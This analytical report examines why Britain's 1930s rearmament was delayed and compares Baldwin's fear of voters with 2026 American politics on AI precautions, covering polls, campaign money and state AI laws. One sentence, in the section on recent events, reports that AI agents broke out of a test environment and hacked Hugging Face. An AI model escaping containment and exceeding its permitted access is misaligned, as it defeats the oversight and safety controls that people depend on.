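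The delay also differed between the services. In 1934–35, the financial year that began weeks after Baldwin promised air parity, the RAF spent £17.6 million, slightly less than the £17.8 million it had spent in 1930–31. Its spending then rose to £27.5 million in 1935–36 and £133.8 million in 1938–39, nearly eight times its 1934–35 level. Over the same four years, the army's spending tripled and the navy's more than doubled.

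### Which brake was on

The Cabinet's main decisions before the German annexation of Austria had different causes, and one of them speeded rearmament up.

| Decision | Main influence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 1932: drop the Ten Year Rule without more money | Money | The Cabinet's warning about the "very serious" financial situation |
| July 1934: cut the first programme from £71 million to about £50 million | Money and strategy | Chamberlain's wish to protect the recovery, and his preference for aircraft over an army |
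| May 1935: aim for 1,500 home aircraft two years earlier than the Air Staff wanted | Uncertain intelligence, which here meant more haste | Ministers' belief in Hitler's claim to parity |
| July 1935 to February 1936: leave the larger programme until after the election | Voters, and unfinished plans | Baldwin's promise of no "great armaments" |
| February to November 1936: rearm without disturbing trade, and refuse a Ministry of Supply | Industry and money | Inskip's and Hoare's fears for exports and commerce |
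| December 1937 to February 1938: hold five-year spending near £1,500 million | Money and strategy | Inskip's review, which put a Continental army last |

Voters were the main influence on only one of these six decisions. They may also have had some effect on the shape of the 1934 programme, but the press was then asking for more aircraft.

Defence spending had critics besides peace campaigners. Crafts and Mills (2012), in *Rearmament to the Rescue?*, record that The Economist deplored a "retrograde tendency" towards higher defence estimates in 1933. They also report that after the Ten Year Rule ended, Chamberlain was thinking of an increase of only about 10 per cent by 1935. He would have found support in the financial press for rearming slowly.

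Voters can reasonably be blamed for a delay of about two years at most. Baldwin's own explanation covers the period from the East Fulham by-election in October 1933 to the winter of 1934–35, and Churchill's complaint about wasted time covers the nine months from July 1935 to March 1936. But in the earlier period the Disarmament Conference was still meeting, the Treasury opposed large increases, and officials thought they had until 1939. In the later period the Defence Requirements Committee was still working on its report, and Crafts and Mills date the first sharp rise in spending to the summer of 1935, before the election. The time lost to voters alone was more likely less than a year.

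No one can estimate exactly how much time was lost to each cause, because the causes overlapped. Even if voters had been keen on weapons in 1934, Chamberlain would have wanted to protect the budget. He did most to limit the programmes, yet he wanted to make rearmament the main issue of the 1935 election, so he was less afraid of the voters than Baldwin was. This is good evidence that concern about the budget would have slowed rearmament even without any fear of an election.

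The case for blaming voters for the delay is very weak after February 1936. On 7 March 1938, five days before German troops entered Austria, Chamberlain opened the defence debate by telling the Commons that people throughout the country were convinced that rearmament had been unavoidable and must be "carried through to the end" (Hansard (1938)). He said the £1,500 million announced a year earlier was no longer enough, yet he still hoped to rearm "without undue acceleration".

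### What orders placed in 1934 would have bought

Restoring the £21 million that ministers cut from the first programme would have made little difference to the forces as a whole. Spread over five years, it came to about £4 million a year, less than four per cent of what the services spent in 1934–35. But it was a great deal of money for the army, enough to have paid for 13 years of weapons and stores at the 1932–33 rate of £1.6 million a year.

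A much bigger programme would have meant ordering more than officials had asked for. If ministers had spent the extra money on aircraft in 1934, they would have bought biplane fighters such as the Hawker Fury and Gloster Gauntlet, which were about 100 miles an hour slower than the monoplanes that fought the Battle of Britain.

Baldwin used a version of this argument in November 1936 to explain why deliveries were late. According to Hansard, he said that large orders for existing types would have let the government "put in the shop window a larger number of machines" sooner, but the force would have been less effective. The Air Ministry had instead ordered new designs in bulk before it had finished testing them. Baldwin claimed that this halved the time they took to build but caused some trouble with the first machines.

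He was talking about the programme due for completion in 1937, but the argument applies even more strongly to 1934, because the best new fighters had not yet flown. The Hurricane prototype first flew in November 1935 and the Spitfire prototype in March 1936. The Air Ministry ordered both in quantity in June 1936. The Hurricane reached its first squadron in December 1937, 18 months after the order, and the Spitfire in August 1938, after 26 months.

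Radar also came too late to be ordered in 1934. In February 1935 Robert Watson-Watt, a government scientist, showed that a receiver on the ground could detect radio waves reflected by an aircraft. By the outbreak of war a chain of radar stations watched much of the south and east coasts. Until then, Baldwin's claim that the bomber would always get through had fairly described the problem, and a fleet of biplanes would not have solved it.

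His shop-window argument is a good reason for not buying thousands of aircraft in 1934, but ministers did not follow it consistently. The July 1934 programme put nearly everything into front-line squadrons to impress Hitler. The argument also does not justify failing to spend money on things that would go out of date more slowly.

Factories are the best example of lost time. In 1936 the government began to build "shadow" factories at its own expense for motor manufacturers to run. Baldwin explained that they would produce extra aero-engines and give the firms practice in the work they would have to do in wartime. If ministers had approached the motor manufacturers in 1934, the firms could have gained that practice two years earlier, whatever engine the RAF then chose. The Spitfire took 26 months to reach a squadron, which suggests that production was at least as slow as design, and more factory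 capacity would have helped to speed it up.

Private investors might have paid for some of the new capacity. Crafts and Mills note that 20 of the 27 aircraft-making ventures that offered shares to the public between the wars did so from July 1934 to June 1936, when defence spending had hardly begun to rise. Investors were evidently willing to fund capacity for orders they expected. But to encourage them on a larger scale in 1934, the government would have had to announce a large programme, and fear of the voters could have done real damage by deterring ministers from doing so. Buying machine tools needed much less publicity, and Churchill was probably right that ministers could have done it before the 1935 election without serious political trouble.

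Training people took even longer than preparing factories. With three years' training, mechanics recruited in 1934 would have been ready in 1937, while those recruited under the 1936 programme would not be ready until 1939. Slow biplanes would have been good enough for teaching pilots.

Early funding would have helped the army most. *Interwar* says that by September 1939 Germany had built 3,890 armoured vehicles and Britain 146, although the British figure seems to leave out light tanks, which made up much of the German total. The divisions that went to France that month were short of specialist weapons, ammunition, spare parts and radios. None of these required a breakthrough such as radar, and an army with a firm role could have ordered them years earlier.

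By the time Germany attacked in May 1940, British and French factories were outproducing Germany's. In the first half of that year they produced 1,412 tanks to Germany's 558, and from January to May they built aircraft at twice the German rate. An earlier start would have gotten more of that equipment to trained soldiers. But it might not have saved France. *Interwar* describes a consensus among historians that the Allies already had enough equipment in 1940 to avoid defeat.

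### Whether Britain could have paid for it

Historians who blame the Treasury argue that Britain could have afforded to begin rearming earlier. Robert Shay, in *British Rearmament in the Thirties* (1977), criticised ministers for putting financial stability and the goodwill of business ahead of military need. Christopher Price, in *Britain, America and Rearmament in the 1930s* (2001), argued that the Treasury's attachment to an open world economy and to co-operation with the United States limited rearmament more than any lack of resources did.

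Crafts and Mills (2013), in the published version of *Rearmament to the Rescue?*, estimated the fiscal multiplier for defence spending, the amount by which national output rises for each extra pound the government spends. This is difficult because firms start building factories when they hear about future orders, before the government has spent the money. Crafts and Mills therefore used interwar issues of The Economist to estimate how much defence spending its readers expected at each date, and compared changes in those expectations with quarterly output.

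They found a multiplier between 0.3 and 0.8. Each extra pound of defence spending raised output by 30 to 80 pence, so some of it replaced private purchases. Their 2012 draft puts the increase in defence spending between 1934 and 1938 at £204 million, which at these rates would have added about 1.2 to 3.3 per cent to national output in 1938. The draft estimated a gain of about 7 per cent, mainly because it counted the factories that firms built in anticipation. They later reduced this estimate to 5 per cent at most.

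These results support the Treasury in one respect. Its officials believed that the multiplier was positive but less than one, and they were right that making weapons would take some workers and materials away from other uses. Crafts and Mills also point out that public debt never fell below 140 per cent of GDP in these years and reached nearly 180 per cent in 1933, so it was reasonable to worry about more borrowing.

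But *Fiscal Policy in a Depressed Economy* (2013), by the same authors, suggests that bankruptcy was a distant danger. It describes a "fiscal free lunch" in Britain in the later 1930s, meaning that government spending paid for by borrowing would have improved the public finances enough to cover the interest on the extra debt. This was not true before Britain left the gold standard in 1931. The Chancellor who limited the programme in 1934 was applying lessons from a crisis that had happened under the gold standard.

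The Treasury's worry about foreign currency was sounder than its worry about debt, because Britain needed dollars to pay for imported metals and machine tools, and a healthy budget would not have provided them. This is the main reason to take seriously George Peden's defence of Treasury policy in *British Rearmament and the Treasury* (1979). Peden argued that Treasury control did some good because it forced the services to decide what mattered most. The RAF's share of defence spending rose from 15 per cent in 1934–35 to 35 per cent in 1938–39, which helped Britain in 1940. But the control did not always work, as the War Office's cuts to its anti-aircraft guns showed.

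Judging by the trade figures, the currency problem seems not to have been urgent yet when ministers first used it to justify delay. Chamberlain told the Commons in March 1938 that exports had risen from £426 million in 1935 to £522 million in 1937, and presented this as the reward for not disturbing trade. That £96 million increase equalled more than three-quarters of the rise in defence spending over the same two years. Rising prices account for some of it, but industry was supplying more foreign customers as well as the armed services. The serious drain on Britain's reserves began only in the spring of 1938.

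Shay and Price's case is therefore strongest for 1934 to 1937, when rearming faster would have cost least. By 1939 the Treasury's warnings were coming true. Parliament approved the £400 million defence loan in 1937, although the Council on Geostrategy, in a modern critique of the "rationing" of rearmament, dates it to 1935. The services therefore had to manage without large-scale borrowing for defence for the first three years after the committee's warning.

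### Skilled workers and existing strength

Money alone could not remove the shortage of skilled engineering workers. R. A. C. Parker's 1981 article on the Treasury, the trade unions and skilled labour examined this shortage and the government's slowness in seeking an agreement with the engineering unions. The trouble aircraft firms had finding skilled men for Scheme L in 1938 supports his account.

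The shortage of trained workers is an argument for starting earlier, because training takes time. About 13 per cent of the workforce was unemployed in 1934. A training scheme begun then, with the unions' agreement, would have had four years to produce results before the government asked the aircraft industry to triple its workforce in a few months. It would also have been easier to defend to a peace-minded public than an order for bombers.

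David Edgerton doubts that Britain was as weak as this argument assumes. His *Warfare State* (2006) describes a country that kept a large navy, a strong arms industry and advanced military technology between the wars, and rejects the picture of it as disarmed and peace-loving. *Interwar* has some figures that support him. In the mid-1920s Britain spent almost as large a share of its GDP on defence as it had in the years before 1914. The French War Ministry estimated that in 1928 Germany spent only 28 per cent as much as Britain. Ten years later French intelligence thought that Britain and the Dominions together had the largest defence budget in the world.

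Edgerton is right that Britain had not disarmed, but its large budget did not make it ready to fight Germany. Much of the money paid for ships and overseas garrisons. The regular army stayed at around 200,000 men throughout the 1930s, while the German army grew fivefold between 1932 and 1938. In September 1939 the British and Commonwealth armies had 1.1 million men and Germany's had 3.7 million. Ministers in the 1930s inherited a strong navy and a small army, and the delay did most harm to the army, which was already the weakest service against Germany.

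### Whether earlier arms would have deterred Hitler

Churchill went further than any of these historians, arguing in *The Gathering Storm* that firmness and earlier rearmament could have prevented the Second World War, which he called "the Unnecessary War". Peden's later book, *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement* (2022), compares the two men's policies and examines what difference Churchill's would have made.

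Weapons by themselves would probably not have stopped Hitler. By the summer of 1939 Britain had tripled its defence spending, introduced conscription and promised to fight for Poland. In April the Cabinet had approved plans to field 32 divisions within a year of war breaking out. Hitler invaded Poland anyway. Churchill could answer that Hitler no longer believed British threats by then, because the government had given way over Czechoslovakia the year before. That is plausible, but it would make diplomacy as much to blame as late rearmament.

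Chamberlain told the Commons in March 1938 that a country's economic "staying power" would deter an attacker who could not be sure of winning quickly, but Britain's did not deter Hitler in 1939. Chamberlain also said that comparing the two air forces by their front lines alone was "a delusion and a snare", which was true but convenient for a government that had failed to keep its promise of parity.

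Parker's *Chamberlain and Appeasement* (1993) argues that ministers had real alternatives and that Chamberlain did a great deal to close them off. The most promising would have been a close alliance with France and other threatened states. That would have required an army to send, because in 1938 an ally with only a few divisions could offer France little help in the first months of a war. Extra aircraft could not make up for the decision to put the army last. *Interwar* records that Chamberlain accepted in 1934 that Britain needed an expeditionary force to keep Germany out of the Low Countries. He wanted to spread its cost over a longer period because he did not think Germany would be ready for war within five years. Germany invaded Poland about five and a half years after the committee's report.

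### Buying time and underbalancing

In *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (2008), the political scientists Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy argue that British leaders made concessions to Germany mainly to postpone a war until Britain was better armed. On this view, ministers understood the danger and did not expect the concessions to satisfy Hitler for good.

Ripsman and Levy's account, in which Britain was buying time, explains the air force, and 1938, better than it explains the rearmament programme as a whole. At the time of Munich the RAF had only a few squadrons of Hurricanes and was just beginning to receive Spitfires, and the radar chain was incomplete. All three were in much better order a year later. But a government that is buying time ought to rearm as fast as it can, and British ministers put ordinary trade first until March 1938 and went on rationing the army and navy after that.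 Germany also used the time, roughly doubling its military spending between 1938 and 1939.

In *Unanswered Threats* (2006), Randall Schweller traces "underbalancing", a slow or inadequate response to a dangerous rival, to domestic politics. A state is likely to respond late if its leaders disagree about the threat or the remedy, if they are divided among themselves, if society is divided, or if the government fears losing power. The first two conditions affect whether leaders are willing to act, and the last two affect whether they can raise the money and men.

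Britain fits the part of the theory about disagreement over the remedy. By the end of 1934 most ministers and officials accepted that Germany was dangerous, but the Treasury, the Air Ministry, the Admiralty and the War Office wanted to spend different amounts on different things. Britain fits the part about weak governments much less well, because the National Government had a huge majority throughout, yet Baldwin still worried about losing an election. Philip Williamson quotes a more recent judgement by the historian Peter Clarke that rearmament under Baldwin went more slowly than Churchill wanted but faster than the Opposition wanted. With such a large majority, Baldwin could have moved closer to Churchill's pace than he did.

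## The comparison with unpopular precautions against AI risk

Politicians deciding what to do about artificial intelligence (AI) have a problem that looks like Baldwin's. People who know the technology well have warned of a serious danger, most of the harm they fear has not happened, and precautions would cost money and slow growth now. Baldwin's explanation for waiting fits AI only if leaders accept the warning but hold back because voters oppose the precautions.

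### Earlier uses of the 1930s

The comparison with Baldwin appears to be original to this report. Writers on AI have used other examples from the period. Peregrine Rand, in a published letter summarised in AInauten's *Don't make Marshal Foch's mistake on AI*, likened today's leaders to the French general staff between the wars, who failed to grasp how much technology had changed war since 1918. Rand was complaining about a lack of imagination, whereas Baldwin claimed to have seen the danger and waited for the voters to see it. The historian Niall Ferguson draws on the Cold War instead, arguing that the largely unregulated growth of AI has set off the most dangerous arms race in history, between the United States and China.

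Writers who cite British rearmament mostly apply it to defence spending today, as Chatham House did. British opinion shifted in the 1930s from fear of war to fear of defeat. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, concludes from this that a government wanting sacrifices from voters may do better by describing frightening outcomes than by appealing to national unity.

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught American officials how to use history. Their book *Thinking in Time* (1986) advises readers to list the likenesses and differences before drawing a lesson from an analogy, and to separate what they know about the present from what they presume. The idea that voters would punish a politician for acting against AI risk is a presumption, and pollsters have tested it.

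### Whether leaders accept the warning

The plainest warnings of 2026 came from the companies building the most advanced systems. In September Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, said he agreed, according to the news agency ANI. Amodei wanted outside evaluators working inside the companies, an industry agreement on the pace of development, and co-operation between governments. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, describes company leaders as asking for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

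Recent events supported them. Pointer (2026) reports in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* that OpenAI admitted in July that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an online community for sharing AI software. In September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its next model over safety concerns.

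President Donald Trump did not accept the warning. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, reports that he has called such warnings a "hoax", and at the end of September the Associated Press reported that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. If a leader denies a danger, that is enough to explain why he does little about it. Baldwin's explanation, fear of the voters, can apply only to politicians who believe the warning and keep quiet, and nobody knows how many there are.

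The people giving the warnings also differ. British service chiefs wanted more money for their own services, so the Treasury had some reason to discount their warnings. AI executives are asking for limits on their own business, which makes them more believable, although a large company may gain from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Nick Penniman, who founded the political reform group Issue One, doubts that the executives want much regulation. At a *Newsweek* webinar, he summed up their message as "You can regulate us, set rules for us, but don't really" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

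### What voters tell pollsters

Baldwin had to judge opinion from by-elections and a questionnaire written by campaigners. American politicians have dozens of polls on AI, and most show majorities in favour of precautions.

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a survey by the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago. Its question about the pace of AI did not include any drawback of slowing down, and people can think a technology is moving too fast without being willing to give anything up to slow it. Gallup included a drawback in its question. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, describe a choice between keeping safety rules even if that means slower development and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns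 for regulation, had likely voters choose between pairs of policies and published the results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and the longer *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026).

| Poll | Sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labow | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September 2026 | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, about a quarter right |
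| Vigers and Lall | US adults, 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development is slower, or develop as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% to 9%, with 11% unsure |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| AI Policy Institute | Same | Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% |
| AI Policy Institute | Same | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
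| AI Policy Institute | Same | Required or voluntary government review of the most capable models | 65% to 22% |

The majorities cross party lines. In the AP-NORC survey, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and 79 per cent of Republicans in the Gallup survey wanted to keep the rules. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,330 citizens in February and March and found that 65 per cent, including majorities in both parties, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

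Baldwin's explanation therefore does not fit the American case. He said voters would have rejected the remedy, whereas most Americans tell pollsters they want one. He also thought a democracy had to learn of its danger from events. But most Americans already wanted safety rules ten months before OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack, since Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) dates the Gallup survey to September 2025.

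The Peace Ballot's results depended heavily on its wording, which is a reason to be careful with these figures. The AI Policy Institute wanted a particular answer, as Cecil's committee had. In its own survey, support for banning local data centres, the large buildings that house the computers used for AI, fell from 57 to 38 per cent when people could choose standards instead.

Polls also differ on which voters are most worried. The AI Policy Institute found that concern rose with age, from 41 per cent of voters under 35 to 73 per cent of those over 64. But in the AP-NORC survey, 70 per cent of people under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60 per cent of people aged 60 and over. The questions differed, but the results would give a candidate little help in deciding whether to raise AI with younger or older voters.

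A poll is a harder test of support for stricter AI rules when it names a specific loss. In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to weigh stricter rules against the chance that China would take the lead in AI. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority still chose stricter rules. No poll in the table asked people to accept a higher price or a smaller pay rise themselves, so the polls do not show how much they would give up.

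People also want things that are hard to combine, so a politician can cite public support for either one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of the 2,051 adults surveyed in September wanted AI development to slow down but also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. In Gallup's survey, 79 per cent thought it important for their country to have the most advanced AI. Millions of people who answered the Peace Ballot similarly wanted to stop aggressors but did not support using force.

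### How much voters care

Politicians have little reason to act on broad support for rules if people vote on other issues. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, told the *Newsweek* webinar that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the issues that drove people's votes in November 2026.

However, 23 per cent of voters in an NBC News exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Both results can be right, because Buchanan was apparently ranking issues against one another, while voters in the exit poll were rating the importance of a single issue. Someone may call data centres a major factor and still care more about the price of petrol. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise says that data centres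 were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most crucial issue.

Local votes are firmer evidence because people had to go and cast them. The side against development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped companies build them. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

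But a vote against a data centre is weak evidence of support for safety rules. Many people objected to higher electricity bills, water use or damage to the environment, and some in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless" places where nobody works. Politicians who treat these votes as a demand to control dangerous AI would be repeating Baldwin's mistake of attributing the East Fulham result to one issue when it had several causes. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, dismissed talk of an AI election as "wish-casting" and said the vote was about Trump and the economy. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Buchanan's figure supports him.

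### What politicians may fear instead

Campaign money is the most concrete threat. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wanted light national regulation, started in August 2025 with about $100 million in promised support. Its backers included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* quotes one critic, the campaigner Sacha Haworth, as saying that the network meant to "intimidate" lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out on AI safety".

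The network's best-known target was Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. It spent $8 million against him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June. But Public First, a rival group that favours stricter regulation and has money from Anthropic, spent $15 million supporting him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Since Public First outspent the network, his defeat does not show that industry money can beat anyone who regulates AI. Other politicians could still have taken it as a warning, as Baldwin did with a single by-election.

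Industry groups then became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that they were changing tactics after a backlash in both parties. According to his analysis of election records, cited by HR NEWS (2026) in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, the two largest AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Brockman withdrew a planned gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested.

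Competition with China is a different kind of obstacle, because a politician may sincerely believe that it makes precautions dangerous. Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, the White House's former adviser on AI, have argued that regulation could make the United States lose its lead. Many Americans think it already has. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June which country was further ahead in developing AI, 36 per cent said China and fewer said the United States. Even so, Change Research's result suggests that the argument about China does not persuade most voters to give up stricter rules.

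A politician who warns of a danger may also be called a scaremonger, as Arthur Greenwood called Neville Chamberlain in 1935. The risk of this depends on which danger the politician describes. In an ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll, 73 per cent of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, and 65 per cent saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. Only 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction (40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans). A candidate who asks for safety tests is therefore easier to ridicule for citing extinction than for citing hacking, which most voters consider a high risk.

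This gives politicians a reason to choose the more acceptable argument, which is closer to what Baldwin did in the 1935 campaign than to what he said in 1936. In the campaign he asked for ships and aircraft to support the League, although his advisers were worried mainly about Germany and Japan. A senator worried about losing control of AI could talk about jobs and children instead. That might get a law passed, but the law could then deal with jobs and children rather than loss of control.

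### Candidates and AI in the November elections

Several politicians known for regulating AI won seats in the House of Representatives in November. They included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had written two of the most far-reaching state AI laws. Rutinel made his record on AI central to his campaign (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026). Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won easily, said in his victory speech that technology magnates were building bunkers while warning that their own product risked human extinction. Talking about the most extreme danger evidently did not do him serious harm, although he had already won when he gave the speech.

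The overall totals seem to favour the industry. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 candidates won. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and had said little about AI. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency committees lost nine of the 12 competitive races decided by the next morning. This is also an imperfect measure of how candidates backed by AI money did, because White combines the two industries and the main cryptocurrency committee alone spent $166 million.

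The industry also could not rely on the candidates it helped. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden who now works for a progressive campaign group, said members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of voters than of the industry's spending. His prediction is partly a hope, because he wants more regulation, but Donalds's decision is consistent with it.

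Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, misjudged public opinion by lagging behind it, whereas Baldwin had feared getting ahead of it. Abbott had said that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development", but as opposition grew in 2026, he abruptly promised to stop issuing permits for new data centres. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, told voters that the pause was "in name only", and she beat him. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thought that Abbott might have done better if he had acted earlier and more firmly, but doubted that he would have won. Democrats did well almost everywhere that night, including in South Carolina, so not much of Abbott's defeat can be attributed to AI.

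### A voluntary accord and binding laws

In September 2026 Trump and several major AI companies agreed to a voluntary White House accord under which the companies would accept internal and external reviews. Trump called it a "constitution" with which they would police themselves. Three months earlier, voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey had preferred required government review to voluntary review by 65 to 22 per cent. Trump refused a precaution that most voters wanted, whereas Baldwin said he had delayed one because most voters did not want it. In the AP-NORC survey, 67 per cent of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

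Some states have gone further. Wiener's law in California, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Developers that fail to do so can be fined. New York and Colorado have also passed AI laws. Elected politicians have therefore been able to impose binding rules, and Wiener and Rutinel later won seats in Congress.

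The dispute is now partly about whether these laws will survive. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, the rival campaign groups disagree over whether Congress should replace state laws with a single national system. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 16 per cent of voters would stop states from regulating AI, half would let states regulate it until Congress passes national rules, and 20 per cent would let them continue indefinitely.

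The legislative process in Congress also makes inaction easy. A bill has to pass both houses and avoid a presidential veto, and Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. Baldwin did not face this obstacle, because the National Government could pass any defence budget it liked. An American majority may want a precaution for years without getting it, even if no politician fears the voters.

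### Joining a race and slowing one

Britain rearmed by joining an arms race, while many proposed AI precautions would slow one, so both sides of the AI debate can cite the 1930s. Trump argues about China, much as Churchill did about Germany, that a dangerous rival is building quickly and that the worst mistake is to fall behind. People who want governments to slow AI by agreement have more in common with the campaigners who hoped the Geneva conference would abolish bombers. That conference failed, and the countries that had kept arming were stronger for having done so. The Spectator has asked British ministers to be "honest with the voters" about AI and to speed up the building of AI infrastructure.

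One reply is that the comparison concerns how a democracy treats a warning, whatever the remedy. This is fair, but it makes the comparison much less useful. Baldwin's experience may help a politician decide when to speak plainly to voters, but it is no guide to whether to build AI faster or slower.

A better reply is that some precautions do not depend on what a rival does. At the *Newsweek* webinar, Persily mentioned testing AI systems before release and reporting incidents, and in Gallup's survey 72 per cent wanted independent experts to do the testing. These measures resemble the air-raid precautions that Churchill accused ministers of putting off more than they resemble bombers. Britain could have begun those precautions regardless of its position in the arms race with Germany. Similarly, a country can require safety tests without China's agreement, though companies would still complain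 about the delay.

### Counting aircraft and disputing AI risk

The German threat consisted of things people could count, but nobody has an equivalent figure for AI risk. Some experts deny that the worst danger exists. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, dismisses claims that AI threatens humanity's existence and discusses only why people make them.

British ministers were less certain than this objection suggests, and their forecast of German air strength for 1935 was badly wrong. But they knew what they were trying to count, and better intelligence would have settled the argument. AI researchers can count hacking incidents and measure what models do in tests, yet people who accept the same results still disagree about whether those results point to a catastrophe.

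The atomic bomb is a closer parallel from the same years. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most famous nuclear physicist in Britain, dismissed the idea of useful power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which made the bomb possible. A minister who had asked Rutherford would have heard that there was nothing to fear. But ministers also hear from many inventors with alarming ideas that never work, and Szilard's would have been hard to pick out.

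### Warnings that came true

People remember Churchill's warnings because Germany did go to war. International Churchill Society (2024), in an admiring account, lists other subjects on which critics have faulted his judgement, including Gallipoli, the gold standard, women's suffrage, the Abdication and India. All of these except the Abdication had come up by 1934, so an MP who heard his warnings that year had good reason to be sceptical. The CSIS essay makes the same point about warnings in general, citing the population bomb, peak oil and other predicted catastrophes that did not happen.

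One of the essay's examples weakens its argument. In 2019 a commentator forecast a pandemic that would quickly kill tens of millions of people, and the essay counts this as a failure because Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. That figure includes only the deaths that governments reported. The World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. The commentator exaggerated, but a government that had prepared for a pandemic in 2019 would have benefited within months.

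Neustadt and May describe a case that better supports the sceptics. Early in 1976 doctors found a new strain of swine flu at an American army camp, and officials remembered the epidemic of 1918. President Gerald Ford, who faced an election that year, announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population. More than 40 million people had the vaccine before the government stopped the programme in December, after some of them developed a rare paralysing illness. Ford had acted quickly on an expert warning, as critics say Baldwin should have done, but the epidemic never came.

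Governments have made mistakes by applying the lesson of the 1930s. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965. They concluded from Munich that the stakes were very high, and they drew on the Korean War when choosing how to fight. Khong argues that such comparisons changed which options looked reasonable to leaders, rather than only justifying decisions they had already made. Officials who use Baldwin to argue about AI could make the same mistake if they assume that whoever gives the warning must be another Churchill.

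A government can deal with the risk of false alarms by weighing the burden of a precaution against the harm it might prevent. In 1934, machine tools and training for mechanics would have been useful even if Hitler had fallen the next year, whereas thousands of biplanes would have been wasted without a war and of limited use if one came. Tests and incident reports for AI are much less of a burden than a ban on more powerful systems, so a government can justify them with less certainty about the danger.
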